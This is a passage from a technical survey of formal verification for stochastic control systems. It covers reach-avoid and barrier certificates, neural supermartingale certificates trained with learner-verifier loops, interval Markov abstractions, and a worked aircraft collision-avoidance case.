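Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, do the same for reach-avoid problems. Their certificate is a non-negative function R(x, i), where i is the number of steps left, and it must satisfy the following conditions for some non-negative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ:

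- R(x, i) ≤ 1 + aᵢ on the target set;
- R(x, i) ≤ aᵢ on the unsafe set;
- R(x, 0) ≤ a₀ on all other states, since a system that has not arrived when time runs out has failed;
- R(x, i) ≤ E[R(x', i − 1)] − aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + bᵢ on all other states, for i ≥ 1.

If R(x, H) ≥ c on the initial set, the reach-avoid probability is at least c − a_H − (b₁ + … + b_H). The numbers aᵢ are needed because a polynomial that is exactly zero over a whole region must be zero everywhere. The errors bᵢ can differ from step to step, so a large error at one step does not require equally large errors at the others.

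The main gain in the experiments is that time-varying certificates work with polynomials of low degree. On a benchmark with 50 steps, a time-varying certificate of degree 4 certified a probability of 0.62 and one of degree 6 certified 0.78, while an earlier single-function method needed degree 18 to reach 0.61. On a three-variable aircraft model, a single function for the problem without a deadline certified 0 at degree 20 and 0.90 at degree 24. Time-varying certificates of degree 6 reached 0.55 for 10 steps, 0.82 for 20 and 0.99 for 30.

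The last of these took 19 minutes, against seven for the degree-24 polynomial. In the worst case, computing time grows with (H + 1)³. The lower degree offsets much of this growth. A polynomial in three variables has 2,925 coefficients at degree 24 and only 84 at degree 6, so the 31 small polynomials for H = 30 have fewer coefficients in total than the single large one. None of the test systems contains a neural network, and a horizon of thousands of steps would need thousands of polynomials.

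### When a certificate must exist

A search for a certificate can fail because none exists, even when the property holds. A converse theorem rules this out by proving that a certificate exists whenever the property holds. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) proves such a theorem for infinite-horizon safety. It shows that a system starting at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least p if and only if there is a barrier with β = 0 and B(x₀) ≤ 1 − p.

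Xue proves that the barrier exists by taking B to be the exact probability of ever failing. This function meets all the conditions, but it is what barriers were meant to replace. The theorem therefore confirms that the conditions are not too strict, but does not show how to find B. In the running example, where the probability of staying safe forever is zero, it guarantees only a barrier that certifies p = 0. The linear finite-horizon bound has no such converse, as the ceiling of about 0.87 on the running example shows.

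For reach-avoid problems, Xue's certificate is a function h that is at most 1 on the target set, at most 0 on the unsafe set, and satisfies h(x) ≤ E[h(x')] on all other states. If h is also bounded on the safe set, and the system is certain to eventually reach the target or leave the safe set, then the reach-avoid probability from x₀ is at least h(x₀). Without that certainty, the bound can fail. For example, the state of a car parked outside the target never changes, so h = 1 on every safe state meets the other conditions, although the car never reaches the target. Mazouz and colleagues' finite-horizon bound for a single unchanging function fails for the same reason, since a parked car can also meet its conditions. Their time-varying bound is sound because it requires R(x, 0) to be small wherever the system has not reached the target.

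Xue removes the proviso by discounting. The condition becomes h(x) ≤ λE[h(x')] for some λ between 0 and 1, which in effect counts an arrival at step i as λⁱ instead of 1. For the parked car this means h ≤ λh, so h cannot be positive. A discounted certificate exists for every p strictly below the true reach-avoid probability from x₀, with λ closer to 1 as p approaches the true value. Cao and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether one h and one λ always suffice for every starting state in a continuous set.

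These theorems allow any function as a certificate, but a computer has to search a particular class. Two results for continuous time give conditions under which a polynomial certificate exists. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that one exists whenever the reach-avoid probability is strictly above the threshold at every initial state. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves the same for safety over a finite horizon. Both assume that the noise acts in every direction at every state. Many mechanical models violate this assumption, because random forces act on the velocity directly but on the position only through the velocity.

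If the dynamics are polynomial too, a sum-of-squares search that keeps raising the degree will eventually find such a certificate. Neither theorem gives the required degree in advance, so if the search has failed up to degree 20, the claim may be false or the certificate may need degree 22. A neural controller usually makes the dynamics non-polynomial, and the search is then no longer guaranteed to succeed, even if a polynomial certificate exists.

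In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, a search missed certificates that existed. On a two-variable polynomial system with uniform noise, semidefinite programming, the convex method behind sum-of-squares searches, found a discounted certificate of degree 16 for a threshold of 0.65 in 18 seconds. A search for small neural certificates, which retrained the network on counterexamples for up to ten rounds, found none. An older pair of conditions, which requires a positive probability of staying safe forever as well as arrival, failed on this system at every threshold tested.

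The choice of condition also affected the neural search on an easier linear system. With two hidden layers of four neurons each, the search met a threshold of 0.8 under the discounted condition but not under the one that Žikelić and colleagues use. With eight neurons per layer, it succeeded under both.

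## Reach-avoid certificates learned as neural networks

Neural networks can also serve as reach-avoid certificates, which lets training adjust the certificate and the policy together. Žikelić and colleagues introduced a certificate for this purpose, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM).

### The certificate

For a required probability p below 1, a RASM is a continuous function C of the state that satisfies four conditions:

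- C(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- C(x) ≤ 1 for every x in the initial set I;
- C(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every x in the unsafe set A;
- for some ε > 0, E[C(x')] ≤ C(x) − ε for every x outside the target set G with C(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a function exists, the reach-avoid probability without a deadline is at least p from every initial state. For p = 0.9, C must be at least ten times as large on unsafe states as on initial ones. Multiplying C by 1 − p gives a barrier with η = 1 − p and β = 0, except for two differences in the expectation condition. A RASM must strictly decrease in expectation, but it only has to do so outside the target.

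The proof defines T as the first time the system reaches either the target or a state where C is at least 1/(1 − p). Before T, the expected value of C falls by at least ε per step. C starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so T is at most 1/ε on average and is finite with probability 1. By the maximal inequality for supermartingales, the probability that C reaches 1/(1 − p) before the system reaches the target is at most 1 − p. With probability at least p, the system therefore reaches the target first, and it avoids the unsafe set on the way because C is at least 1/(1 − p) on every unsafe state.

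Only the claim that T is finite needs ε > 0, which rules out the parked car.

In the running example with the controller on, let the target be the states within 0.12 of the centre. Multiplying the earlier certificate x² by 16 gives the RASM C(x) = 16x² for p = 0.9375. Its expected change in one step is 0.16 − 12x², which is at most −0.0128 outside the target, so ε = 0.0128. The proof bounds the average of T by 1/0.0128 ≈ 78 steps, but the true average from the worst starting point is about two.

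The bound on T also gives a guarantee with a deadline. The system is still on its way after H steps with probability at most 1/(εH), so it reaches the target safely within H steps with probability at least p − 1/(εH). In the example, the deadline lowers the guaranteed probability by less than 0.01 for H = 10,000, but for H = 10 no guarantee remains.

If there is no unsafe set, the third condition is unnecessary and the certificate can prove that the system reaches the target with probability 1. The certificate is then a ranking supermartingale, which computer scientists first used to prove that programs with random choices terminate.

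### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units for both the policy and the certificate. The certificate's output passes through the function ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so the first condition holds automatically. They first train the policy alone by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. They then alternate between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite list of states, and the verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold everywhere.

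The learner minimises a loss with one term for each of the other three conditions:

- the largest excess of C over 1 at the listed initial states;
- the largest shortfall of C below 1/(1 − p) at the listed unsafe states;
- the average violation of the expected fall at the listed states outside the target, where the learner estimates E[C(x')] from a sample of next states.

A further term penalises large Lipschitz constants, because these force the verifier to use a finer grid.

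The verifier's hardest task is to prove the expected fall. It lays a grid over the state space so that every state x lies within a distance τ of some grid point g. Let L_C, L_π and L_f be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics. Moving from g to x changes the action by at most L_π·τ. For the same noise, the next state then changes by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and the certificate's value there by at most L_C·L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. The current value C(x) also differs from C(g) by up to L_C·τ. The verifier adds these two changes and checks at each relevant grid point that

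E[C(g')] < C(g) − τK, with K = L_C · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1),

where g' is the next state from g. If the check succeeds at all of them, C falls in expectation at the states in between as well. Since the grid is finite, the smallest remaining margin can serve as ε.

The running example shows how large the grid can get. If we cut the noise off at ±0.5, the state stays between −1 and 1. Then L_C = 32, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, which gives K = 80. The expected fall is only 0.0128 at the edge of the target, so τ must be below 0.00016, and a uniform grid needs about 5,500 points. With as many points per axis, a four-dimensional system would need about 10¹⁵. The grid has to be this fine partly because the formula for K ignores that the controller's action opposes the state. The formula therefore allows the closed loop to stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, when it actually halves them.

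The verifier bounds the expected value on the left of the check by cutting the range of the noise into cells, as Mathiesen and colleagues do for neural barriers, and applying interval bound propagation to each cell. In the running example, cells a tenth of a standard deviation wide overestimate the expectation by about 0.015 at the edge of the target. This exceeds the available margin of 0.0128, so the verifier must partition the noise finely too.

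The conditions on initial and unsafe states involve only C itself, and the verifier checks them by interval bound propagation on every grid cell that intersects the initial or unsafe set.

When a check fails, the verifier passes the states where it failed to the learner as counterexamples. The learner adds them to its list and retrains, and the next check uses a finer grid. The loop continues until it produces a proof or reaches the time limit, three hours in these experiments, without an answer.

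### First results

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks with two-dimensional state spaces. The highest thresholds they could certify were 93.3% for a linear system with limited control force, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum, and 90.4% for a task in which an agent must pass between two obstacles to reach its target.

For comparison, they trained a ranking supermartingale without regard to the unsafe set, then measured how much higher it was on unsafe states than on initial ones. This certified a reach-avoid probability of 83.4% on the linear system and 47.9% on the pendulum, and it failed on the obstacle task. The function was trained only to decrease on the way to the target, so it need not be high on the unsafe states.

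In a second experiment, each policy received only 20 iterations of reinforcement learning instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also retrain the policy, it certified 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. These guarantees apply only to the retrained policies, not to the original ones.

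The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% certified for the same task after longer initial training, so the certified number depends on how well the search for a certificate went as well as on the quality of the initial policy.

### Certifying higher probabilities

For p = 0.999999, a RASM must be at most 1 on the initial states and at least a million on the unsafe states. If these sets are a distance d apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d, which is 9/d for p = 0.9 and almost 10⁶/d for p = 0.999999.

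At an initial state, C is at most 1 and its expected next value is at least 0, so the check can succeed there only if τK is below 1. The lower bound on K rises by a factor of about 110,000 as p goes from 0.9 to 0.999999, so the grid has to become finer by about the same factor. In two dimensions, a uniform grid would then need about 10¹⁰ times as many points.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM instead. Writing c for this function, the conditions become:

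- c(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set;
- c(x) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set;
- for some ε > 0, ln E[exp(c(x'))] ≤ c(x) − ε for every x outside the target with c(x) < ln(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.999999, the required height falls from a million to 13.8. For p = 0.9 it is 2.3, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.999999 multiplies the minimum slope by 6 instead of 110,000.

The function exp(c) is an ordinary RASM, so the logarithmic form can certify only what some RASM could, but it makes the certificate easier to learn and check. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes c(x') by at most τK, where K is now L_c·L_f·(L_π + 1), and so multiplies exp(c(x')) by at most exp(τK). The safety margin is therefore proportional to the certificate's local value, whereas the ordinary check subtracts a fixed amount large enough for the steepest part of the certificate.

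Badings and colleagues compare the logarithmic and ordinary checks for p = 0.9999 at a state where c = 5, so that exp(c) ≈ 148.4. With τK = 0.02, the logarithmic check requires the expected next value of exp(c) to be below 145.5. The ordinary check subtracts 200 from exp(c), so the expected next value would have to be below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. The ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer along every axis to raise this limit to 145.5.

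The running example has a logarithmic certificate that we can write down. Let the target be all states within 0.21 of the centre, and take c(x) = 30(x² − 0.0625). By the Gaussian formula used earlier for exp(30(x² − 1)),

ln E[exp(c(x'))] − c(x) = 0.458 − 11.25x²,

which is below −0.03 everywhere outside the target. At the edge of the safe set, c is 28.125, so the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − exp(−28.125) ≈ 1 − 6.1 × 10⁻¹³. The slope of c at that edge is 60, while the slope of exp(c) is about 10¹⁴.

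The logarithmic form makes the third condition stricter than requiring c itself to fall on average, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. In the experiments, the benefit of the lower height outweighed this drawback.

Badings and colleagues also tighten the bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Multiplying the layers' constants covers the worst case, in which the largest change in one layer always reaches the most sensitive neuron of the next. They give each neuron a weight for its influence on the output, working backwards from the last layer. They also write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. For the linear half, they can multiply the weight matrices of neighbouring layers before bounding the result, so that positive and negative effects cancel. On a small example network, multiplying the layers' constants gives 10, the weights reduce this to 6, and both ideas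 together give 4, the exact value. For the networks in their experiments, the calculation takes about 0.2 seconds. A competing solver, LipBaB, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound.

Their verifier also refines the grid only where a check fails. If the certificate violates a condition at a grid point, refining the grid cannot fix it, so the verifier returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. In the running example with C(x) = 16x², the margin grows quickly away from the target, so a grid with locally adapted spacing needs about 110 points instead of 5,500.

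They tested four versions of the verifier on the three tasks above and on a harder layout of the linear system. The table gives the highest of seven thresholds, from 80% to 99.9999%, at which at least eight of ten runs succeeded within 30 minutes.

| Task | Neither improvement | Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
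| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Obstacles | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

With both improvements, the average time at 99.9999% was between 42 seconds and about three minutes. On the linear system, the average time did not exceed that at 80%. The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, but the harder layout needed both improvements.

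With three state variables, the method certified 99.9999% for a triple integrator (a chain in which each variable is the rate of change of the next) in under eight minutes on average. For a planar robot, it certified 99.99% in about seven minutes but failed at 99.9999%. With four state variables, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes in five of ten runs.

Initial policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms also mostly led to a proof at 99.9999%, although no single choice of settings worked for every task. Policies with more initial training tended to take slightly longer to verify, which Badings and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overtraining for reward.

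These probabilities all apply to a model with a known, bounded noise distribution. The practical meaning of a figure such as 99.9999% also depends on how often a machine in service performs the task and for how long.

### Continuous time

A certificate for a discrete-time model covers the state only at the time steps, so a physical system could enter the unsafe set between two of them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, avoid this gap by working with a stochastic differential equation,

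dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + g(x) dw,

where f is the average direction of motion, g is the strength of the noise and w is Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent Gaussian increments.

Here there is no next state at which to evaluate the certificate. Its expected rate of change takes the place of the expected fall. In one dimension this rate is

f(x, π(x)) · C'(x) + ½ · g(x)² · C''(x),

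where C' and C'' are the first and second derivatives of C. The second term comes from the noise, which raises the average of a function that curves upwards even when it pushes equally in both directions. For f = −ax, constant noise strength s and C = x², the rate is s² − 2ax², the counterpart of 0.01 − 0.75x² in the running example. If the rate is below some negative constant outside the target, and C is at most α on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set, then the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/β.

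The certificate needs smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs because its rate of change involves second derivatives. Neustroev and colleagues train the certificate on sampled states, then divide the state space into cells. They use interval bound propagation to bound both the certificate and its rate of change on each cell. The bounds on the rate are much looser than those on the certificate, so many cells fail at first. The verifier splits each failed cell in half along every axis and tries again.

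The experiments produced certificates for two systems with two state variables each: an inverted pendulum under a neural controller, and a geometric Brownian motion, whose noise is proportional to its state. Training needed about three rounds of verification for the pendulum and eleven for the Brownian motion, at 15 to 21 seconds per round.

The certificates are also meant to prove that the system stays in the target after reaching it. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at an equilibrium inside the target, which is true for the geometric Brownian motion but not for the pendulum. The pendulum's noise is constant, so it cannot stay in the target forever, though this does not affect the reach-avoid guarantee.

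### Building the conditions into training

In the methods described so far, the learner reduces violations at individual states, and only the verifier checks the states in between. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification for continuous-time systems. They divide the state space into cells and compute guaranteed bounds on the certificate and its rate of change over each cell. The loss is the sum of the worst violations that these bounds allow. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold in every cell, and training has produced a proof without a separate verifier.

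This works because interval bounds are formulas in the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. This pushes the network towards certificates that are easy to bound as well as valid. Periodically, the algorithm splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin. Kong and colleagues also prove that if a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss tends to zero as the cells shrink.

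They compared their method with that of Neustroev and colleagues, without the stay condition, at a threshold of 95%. On the pendulum, their method needed 9,227 cells instead of 49,306, but took 423 seconds instead of 129. On a three-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, the older method ran out of memory, while theirs succeeded in 11 minutes. Their method took 71 minutes in four dimensions, and almost 32 hours and 342,208 cells in five.

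The same loss can also train the controller, since the controller affects the rate of change. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems with two or three state variables, again at 95%. The most realistic was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which must move safely from near-hover to forward flight. Training took almost 23 hours. In simulation, all four controllers reached their targets safely in every run.

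For higher dimensions, they offer a weaker guarantee based on randomly sampled states. They fix all layers of a trained certificate except the last and choose the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at up to a million samples. This is a linear program, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the dimension. On a ten-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, it took 94 seconds and gave a nominal reach-avoid probability above 0.9999. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except on a region that has at most 0.013% probability under the sampling distribution.

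If the sampling is uniform, that region can be a ten-dimensional box that has only 0.013% of the volume but covers 41% of the range of every variable. The reach-avoid bound is valid only if the conditions also hold inside the region, because the system might pass through it often or get stuck there. The result is therefore evidence for a certificate, but not a proven lower bound on the reach-avoid probability.

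These methods have produced proofs that cover every state for systems with at most five dimensions. The five-dimensional system is a test process whose average motion is linear. For neural controllers trained together with their certificates, the maximum is four dimensions, which Badings and colleagues reached in half of their runs. By comparison, a drone modelled as a rigid body has twelve state variables: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate.

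### Tasks that never end

Reach-avoid covers tasks that finish, but a patrol robot may have to return to its charger repeatedly or answer every alarm. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gives certificates for a broad class of such requirements, called ω-regular properties. These include everything expressible in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about infinite runs.

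Their basic requirement uses two sets of states, which we can call requests and responses. A run meets it if it visits requests only finitely often or responses infinitely often. The certificate, a Streett supermartingale, is a non-negative function that

- falls in expectation by at least some ε > 0 at requests that are not also responses;
- may rise in expectation by up to a fixed amount at responses;
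- does not rise in expectation anywhere else.

Each unanswered request reduces a quantity that cannot go below zero, and only responses can increase it. The probability of infinitely many requests but only finitely many responses is therefore zero. For more complicated requirements, Abate and colleagues run a finite automaton alongside the system to track progress and find one certificate for each pair of requests and responses that the automaton produces.

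In the running example with the controller on, suppose every state is a request and the states within 0.12 of the centre are the responses. In expectation, x² falls by at least 0.0008 outside the responses and rises by at most 0.01 inside them. The system therefore returns to within 0.12 of the centre infinitely often with probability 1, even though it leaves the safe set at some point with probability 1.

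This method proves only that a property holds with probability 1, so it cannot certify a probability such as 0.99. The certificates are polynomials or piecewise linear functions, and a solver finds them together with a policy of a similar form. Abate and colleagues tested a prototype on systems with piecewise linear dynamics.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), connects these certificates with reinforcement learning. Many learning algorithms already estimate a value function J(x), the expected sum of future rewards from state x, in which a reward received t steps from now counts γᵗ times its size for some discount factor γ below 1. Suppose the reward is 1 at every response, and also at every state from which no request can ever occur again, and 0 elsewhere. J is then at most 1/(1 − γ), and the paper proves that

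1/(1 − γ) − J(x)

is a Streett supermartingale under two assumptions: the policy meets the requirement with probability 1, and the average time from a request to the next reward is at most some number N.

At a state without a reward, J(x) = γ · E[J(x')]. The expected next value of J is therefore higher than the current one, because the reward is one step closer, and so the certificate falls. At requests, it falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹. For γ = 0.99 and N = 100, this is about 0.0037, on a function that can be as high as 100. A learned value function must be very accurate, because small errors can cancel this decrease.

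Choosing these rewards requires knowing from which states the policy will never meet another request. The paper also gives a second reward design that needs only the specification. The theorems hold for continuous state spaces, but the experiments use small grid worlds with finitely many states, where the value function can be computed exactly by solving a system of equations. The supermartingale conditions held in these experiments, and the model checker PRISM independently confirmed the probabilities. In a continuous state space, reinforcement learning would supply only an approximate value function, so a verifier would still have to check the conditions at every state.

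## Finite models with interval probabilities

An abstraction replaces the continuous state space with a finite model. It groups the states into cells and bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other. The backward recursion then runs on the cells instead of individual states.

### From a closed loop to a finite model

First we divide the safe set into cells, usually boxes on a grid. Each cell becomes a state of the model, and the unsafe set A becomes one more. The state for A is absorbing, meaning the model never leaves it, because a run that has failed cannot become safe again.

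States in the same cell can have different probabilities of moving to a given cell. For each pair of cells i and j, the model therefore stores an interval from the smallest to the largest probability that a state in cell i moves to cell j in one step.

In the running example with the controller on, the mean of the next state is 0.5x, so for x in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 it lies between 0.1 and 0.15. The chance of landing between 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.341 if the mean is 0.1 and 0.383 if it is 0.15, which gives the interval [0.341, 0.383]. Interval bound propagation, which bounds x and π(x) separately, gives only the looser range of 0.05 to 0.2 for the mean, and this widens the probability interval to [0.242, 0.383]. The wider interval still contains every true probability, so the guarantee remains valid but becomes weaker.

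Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, bound the transition probabilities between cells for systems in which the next state is a neural network's output plus Gaussian noise. On each cell they enclose the network between two linear functions, whose values at the cell's corners define a region containing every possible mean of the next state. A change of coordinates makes the noise independent along each axis, so the probability of landing in a given box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, which is easy to bound over all the means in the region. Because every pair of cells needs its own bounds, they simplify the calculation by also enclosing the region in a box, which leaves only a finite number of points to check. The method gave useful guarantees for networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds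 of neurons per layer.

The result is an interval Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. From each state, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution fits within them. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) also has a set of actions, with separate intervals for each action. A chain is enough to model a single fixed policy. Adams and colleagues use an IMDP to choose between neural controllers, where each action can stand for a different controller.

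### The worst case within the intervals

The intervals leave open which distribution applies. To get a safe bound, we assume the worst one at every step. Let F(k, i) be the bound on the failure probability from cell i with H − k steps left. At the horizon it is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for every other cell. Before that, for every safe cell,

F(k, i) = the largest value of Σⱼ tⱼ · F(k+1, j),

where t ranges over all the distributions that fit within the intervals from cell i. For the unsafe state, F is always 1.

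The proof that F is never too low also works backwards from the horizon. Suppose F(k+1, ·) is at least the true failure probability V(k+1, ·) everywhere. From any state x in cell i, the true probabilities of moving to each cell form one of the distributions t, because each lies within its interval and they add up to 1. V(k, x) is therefore at most the sum for that t, and so at most the largest sum.

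Finding the worst distribution only requires sorting the successors by failure value. We give every successor its lower bound, then assign the remaining probability starting with the most dangerous successor, filling each one up to its upper bound before moving to the next.

Suppose a cell has three successors with failure values 0, 0.2 and 1, and intervals [0.6, 0.9], [0.05, 0.3] and [0.01, 0.08]. The lower bounds add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34 to hand out. The most dangerous successor takes 0.07 and reaches its limit of 0.08. The next takes 0.25 and reaches 0.3. The last 0.02 goes to the harmless successor, which ends with 0.62. The failure probability is then

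0.62 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.14.

Filling in the opposite order gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and a failure probability of 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.028. The failure probability from this cell therefore lies between 0.028 and 0.14.

Sorting avoids checking every extreme distribution. The number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially with the number of successors, as Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) note in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. With 21 successors and the interval [0, 2/21] for each, there are almost four million extreme distributions.

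Running the recursion with the most favourable distribution at every step gives an upper limit on the safety probability. The difference between the two results shows how much uncertainty the model leaves. Reach-avoid guarantees use the same model, but set the value to 1 on the target and use the distribution that makes success least likely. When there is a choice of action, the recursion uses the one with the best worst case, a method called robust value iteration.

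Without a deadline, it also matters whether a lower bound is exactly zero. Suppose a robot either stays in its cell or moves to the target, and the interval for moving is [0, 0.2]. In the worst case it never moves, so the certified reach-avoid probability is 0. If the lower bound were 0.001, the robot would be certain to arrive eventually.

### The effect of cell width

For the running example with the controller off, Laurenti and Lahijanian report a certified safety probability of about 0.75 with 20 cells of width 0.1, and 0.975 with 100 cells of width 0.02. The true value is 0.9884. The 20-cell model certifies less than the barrier x², which gives 0.8375, but the 100-cell model certifies more than any barrier can under the linear bound, which gives at most about 0.87 here.

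The coarse model loses so much because, in the worst case, the state can be counted as being at the outer edge of its cell at every step. On average, this moves it outwards by about half a cell width per step. With cells of width 0.1, this adds up to about 0.5 over ten steps, which is most of the distance from the starting point to the edge of the safe set. With cells of width 0.02, it adds up to only about 0.1.

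### Barriers and abstractions compared

Laurenti and Lahijanian trace the difference in accuracy to how each method approximates the recursion for V. A barrier starts from final values that are too high on safe states and then adds the same β at every step. An abstraction starts from the correct final values and calculates every step separately, but takes the worst case over each cell.

This explains why only abstractions converge in general. As the cells shrink, the states in each one become more alike, so taking the worst case over a cell loses less precision. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the certified probability converges to the true one for a bounded box-shaped safe set and transition probabilities that vary smoothly with the state. If the model also includes a choice of actions, the policy computed from it converges to the optimal one. Barriers have no corresponding guarantee,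 except in special cases such as β = 0.

The piecewise constant barriers described earlier use the same cells and the same kind of transition bounds, which allows a direct comparison. Such a barrier has one value bᵢ per cell, and the induction from the barrier proof shows that

F(k, i) ≤ bᵢ + (H − k)β.

With the same cells and intervals, the interval model therefore never certifies a lower probability than the barrier does. The barrier's advantage is that one list of values gives a bound for every horizon.

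The main drawback of abstractions is the number of cells they need. Laurenti and Lahijanian estimate that keeping the error below ε takes a uniform grid of about (ℓHL/ε)ⁿ cells, where n is the number of state variables, ℓ is the side length of the safe set, and L measures how quickly the transition probabilities change with the state. In the running example ℓ = 2, H = 10 and L ≈ 4, so the estimate gives 8,000 cells for an error of 0.01. This estimate is very cautious, since 100 cells already bring the error down to 0.013. But the exponential growth in n is a real obstacle. With 100 cells per axis, a system with four state variables has 100 million cells and 10¹⁶ pairs of cells.

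Barriers also require a lot of computation in high dimensions, even when they need no partition. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that the two methods are complementary. Abstractions give tighter bounds and extend more easily to complicated tasks, while barriers require solving fewer optimisation problems.

An older kind of abstraction picks one representative state per cell and uses its transition probabilities for the whole cell. This gives an ordinary Markov chain, and a separate calculation bounds the error. That error generally grows in proportion to the horizon, and the final bound is usually weaker than with intervals.

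### A worked case: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them to climb or descend, using advice stored in a large numerical table. A neural network trained to imitate the table needs about a thousandth of the storage, but then someone has to show that the network is safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) considers every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's movements stay within fixed limits. Relaxing those limits made some encounters potentially unsafe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead assigns probabilities to the movements and bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision.

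They study open-source networks loosely modelled on ACAS X. The state has five parts:

- the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own, up to 8,000 feet above or below;
- the vertical speed of one's own aircraft, up to 100 feet per second in either direction;
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, with the same limits;
- the time until the two are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, up to 40 seconds;
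- the previous piece of advice.

The system can issue nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It uses a separate network for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 ReLU units. The network scores the nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when the time reaches zero.

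Each step lasts one second. The other aircraft accelerates at g/8 upwards, g/8 downwards, or not at all, with equal probability. The aircraft receiving the advice responds to the previous second's advice, which models a short delay. After any advice other than "clear of conflict", it accelerates in the wrong direction with probability 0.2. Its acceleration also has three possible values, so each step has nine possible pairs of accelerations, all with known probabilities.

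The noise takes only nine values, so the model does not need probability intervals. The uncertainty is in the network's advice and the cell each combination leads to, since both can differ between states in the same cell.

**Bounding the policy.** Katz and colleagues run the network verifier ReluVal on each cell to find every piece of advice the network might give there. If there is more than one, they split the cell and repeat until each cell has a single piece of advice or reaches a minimum size. Before running the verifier, they evaluate the network at the cell's corners. If the advice differs between corners, they can skip the verifier and split the cell only along the axes where the advice changes. This took 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with 42 minutes when they split along every axis and an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

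**Computing the probabilities.** Let F(c) be the bound on the collision probability from cell c. It is 1 for cells that overlap the collision region. For every other cell,

F(c) = the largest value, over the advice possible in c, of Σᵢ pᵢ · (the largest F among the cells that combination i can reach),

where pᵢ is the probability of combination i. This assumes the worst possible advice, and then the worst possible destination for each combination. If the network says "climb" in one corner of a cell and "clear of conflict" everywhere else, the calculation allows either one throughout the cell.

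**Refining the cells.** Assuming the worst destination at each of 40 steps makes the first result useless. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell during the calculation if the cells that one combination can reach have very different values of F, or if different pieces of advice lead to very different values. The table gives their results for a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at 90 feet per second. The probability is the highest bound over all starting cells with 40 seconds to go.

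| Splitting rule | Cells | Computing time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only, before the calculation | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also if destinations differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 4 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also if destinations differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| Also if destinations differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
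| Also if the results of different advice differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

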